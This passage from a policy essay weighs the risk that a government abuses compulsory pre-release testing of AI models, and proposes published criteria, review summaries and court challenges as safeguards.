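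The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power to withhold approval. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) writes that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used. A compulsory test with secret criteria would make retaliation easier, because an official could fail a company's model without having to show why.

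This is a good reason to require publication before, or at least alongside, compulsory access. Congress could write the main criteria into law, require the tester to publish a summary of each review after a short delay, and let developers challenge a refusal in court. The hacking tests could remain classified, and judges could read them in private if necessary. Developers would lose some confidentiality, but they would get a rule they could hold the government to, which Anthropic didn't have in June.
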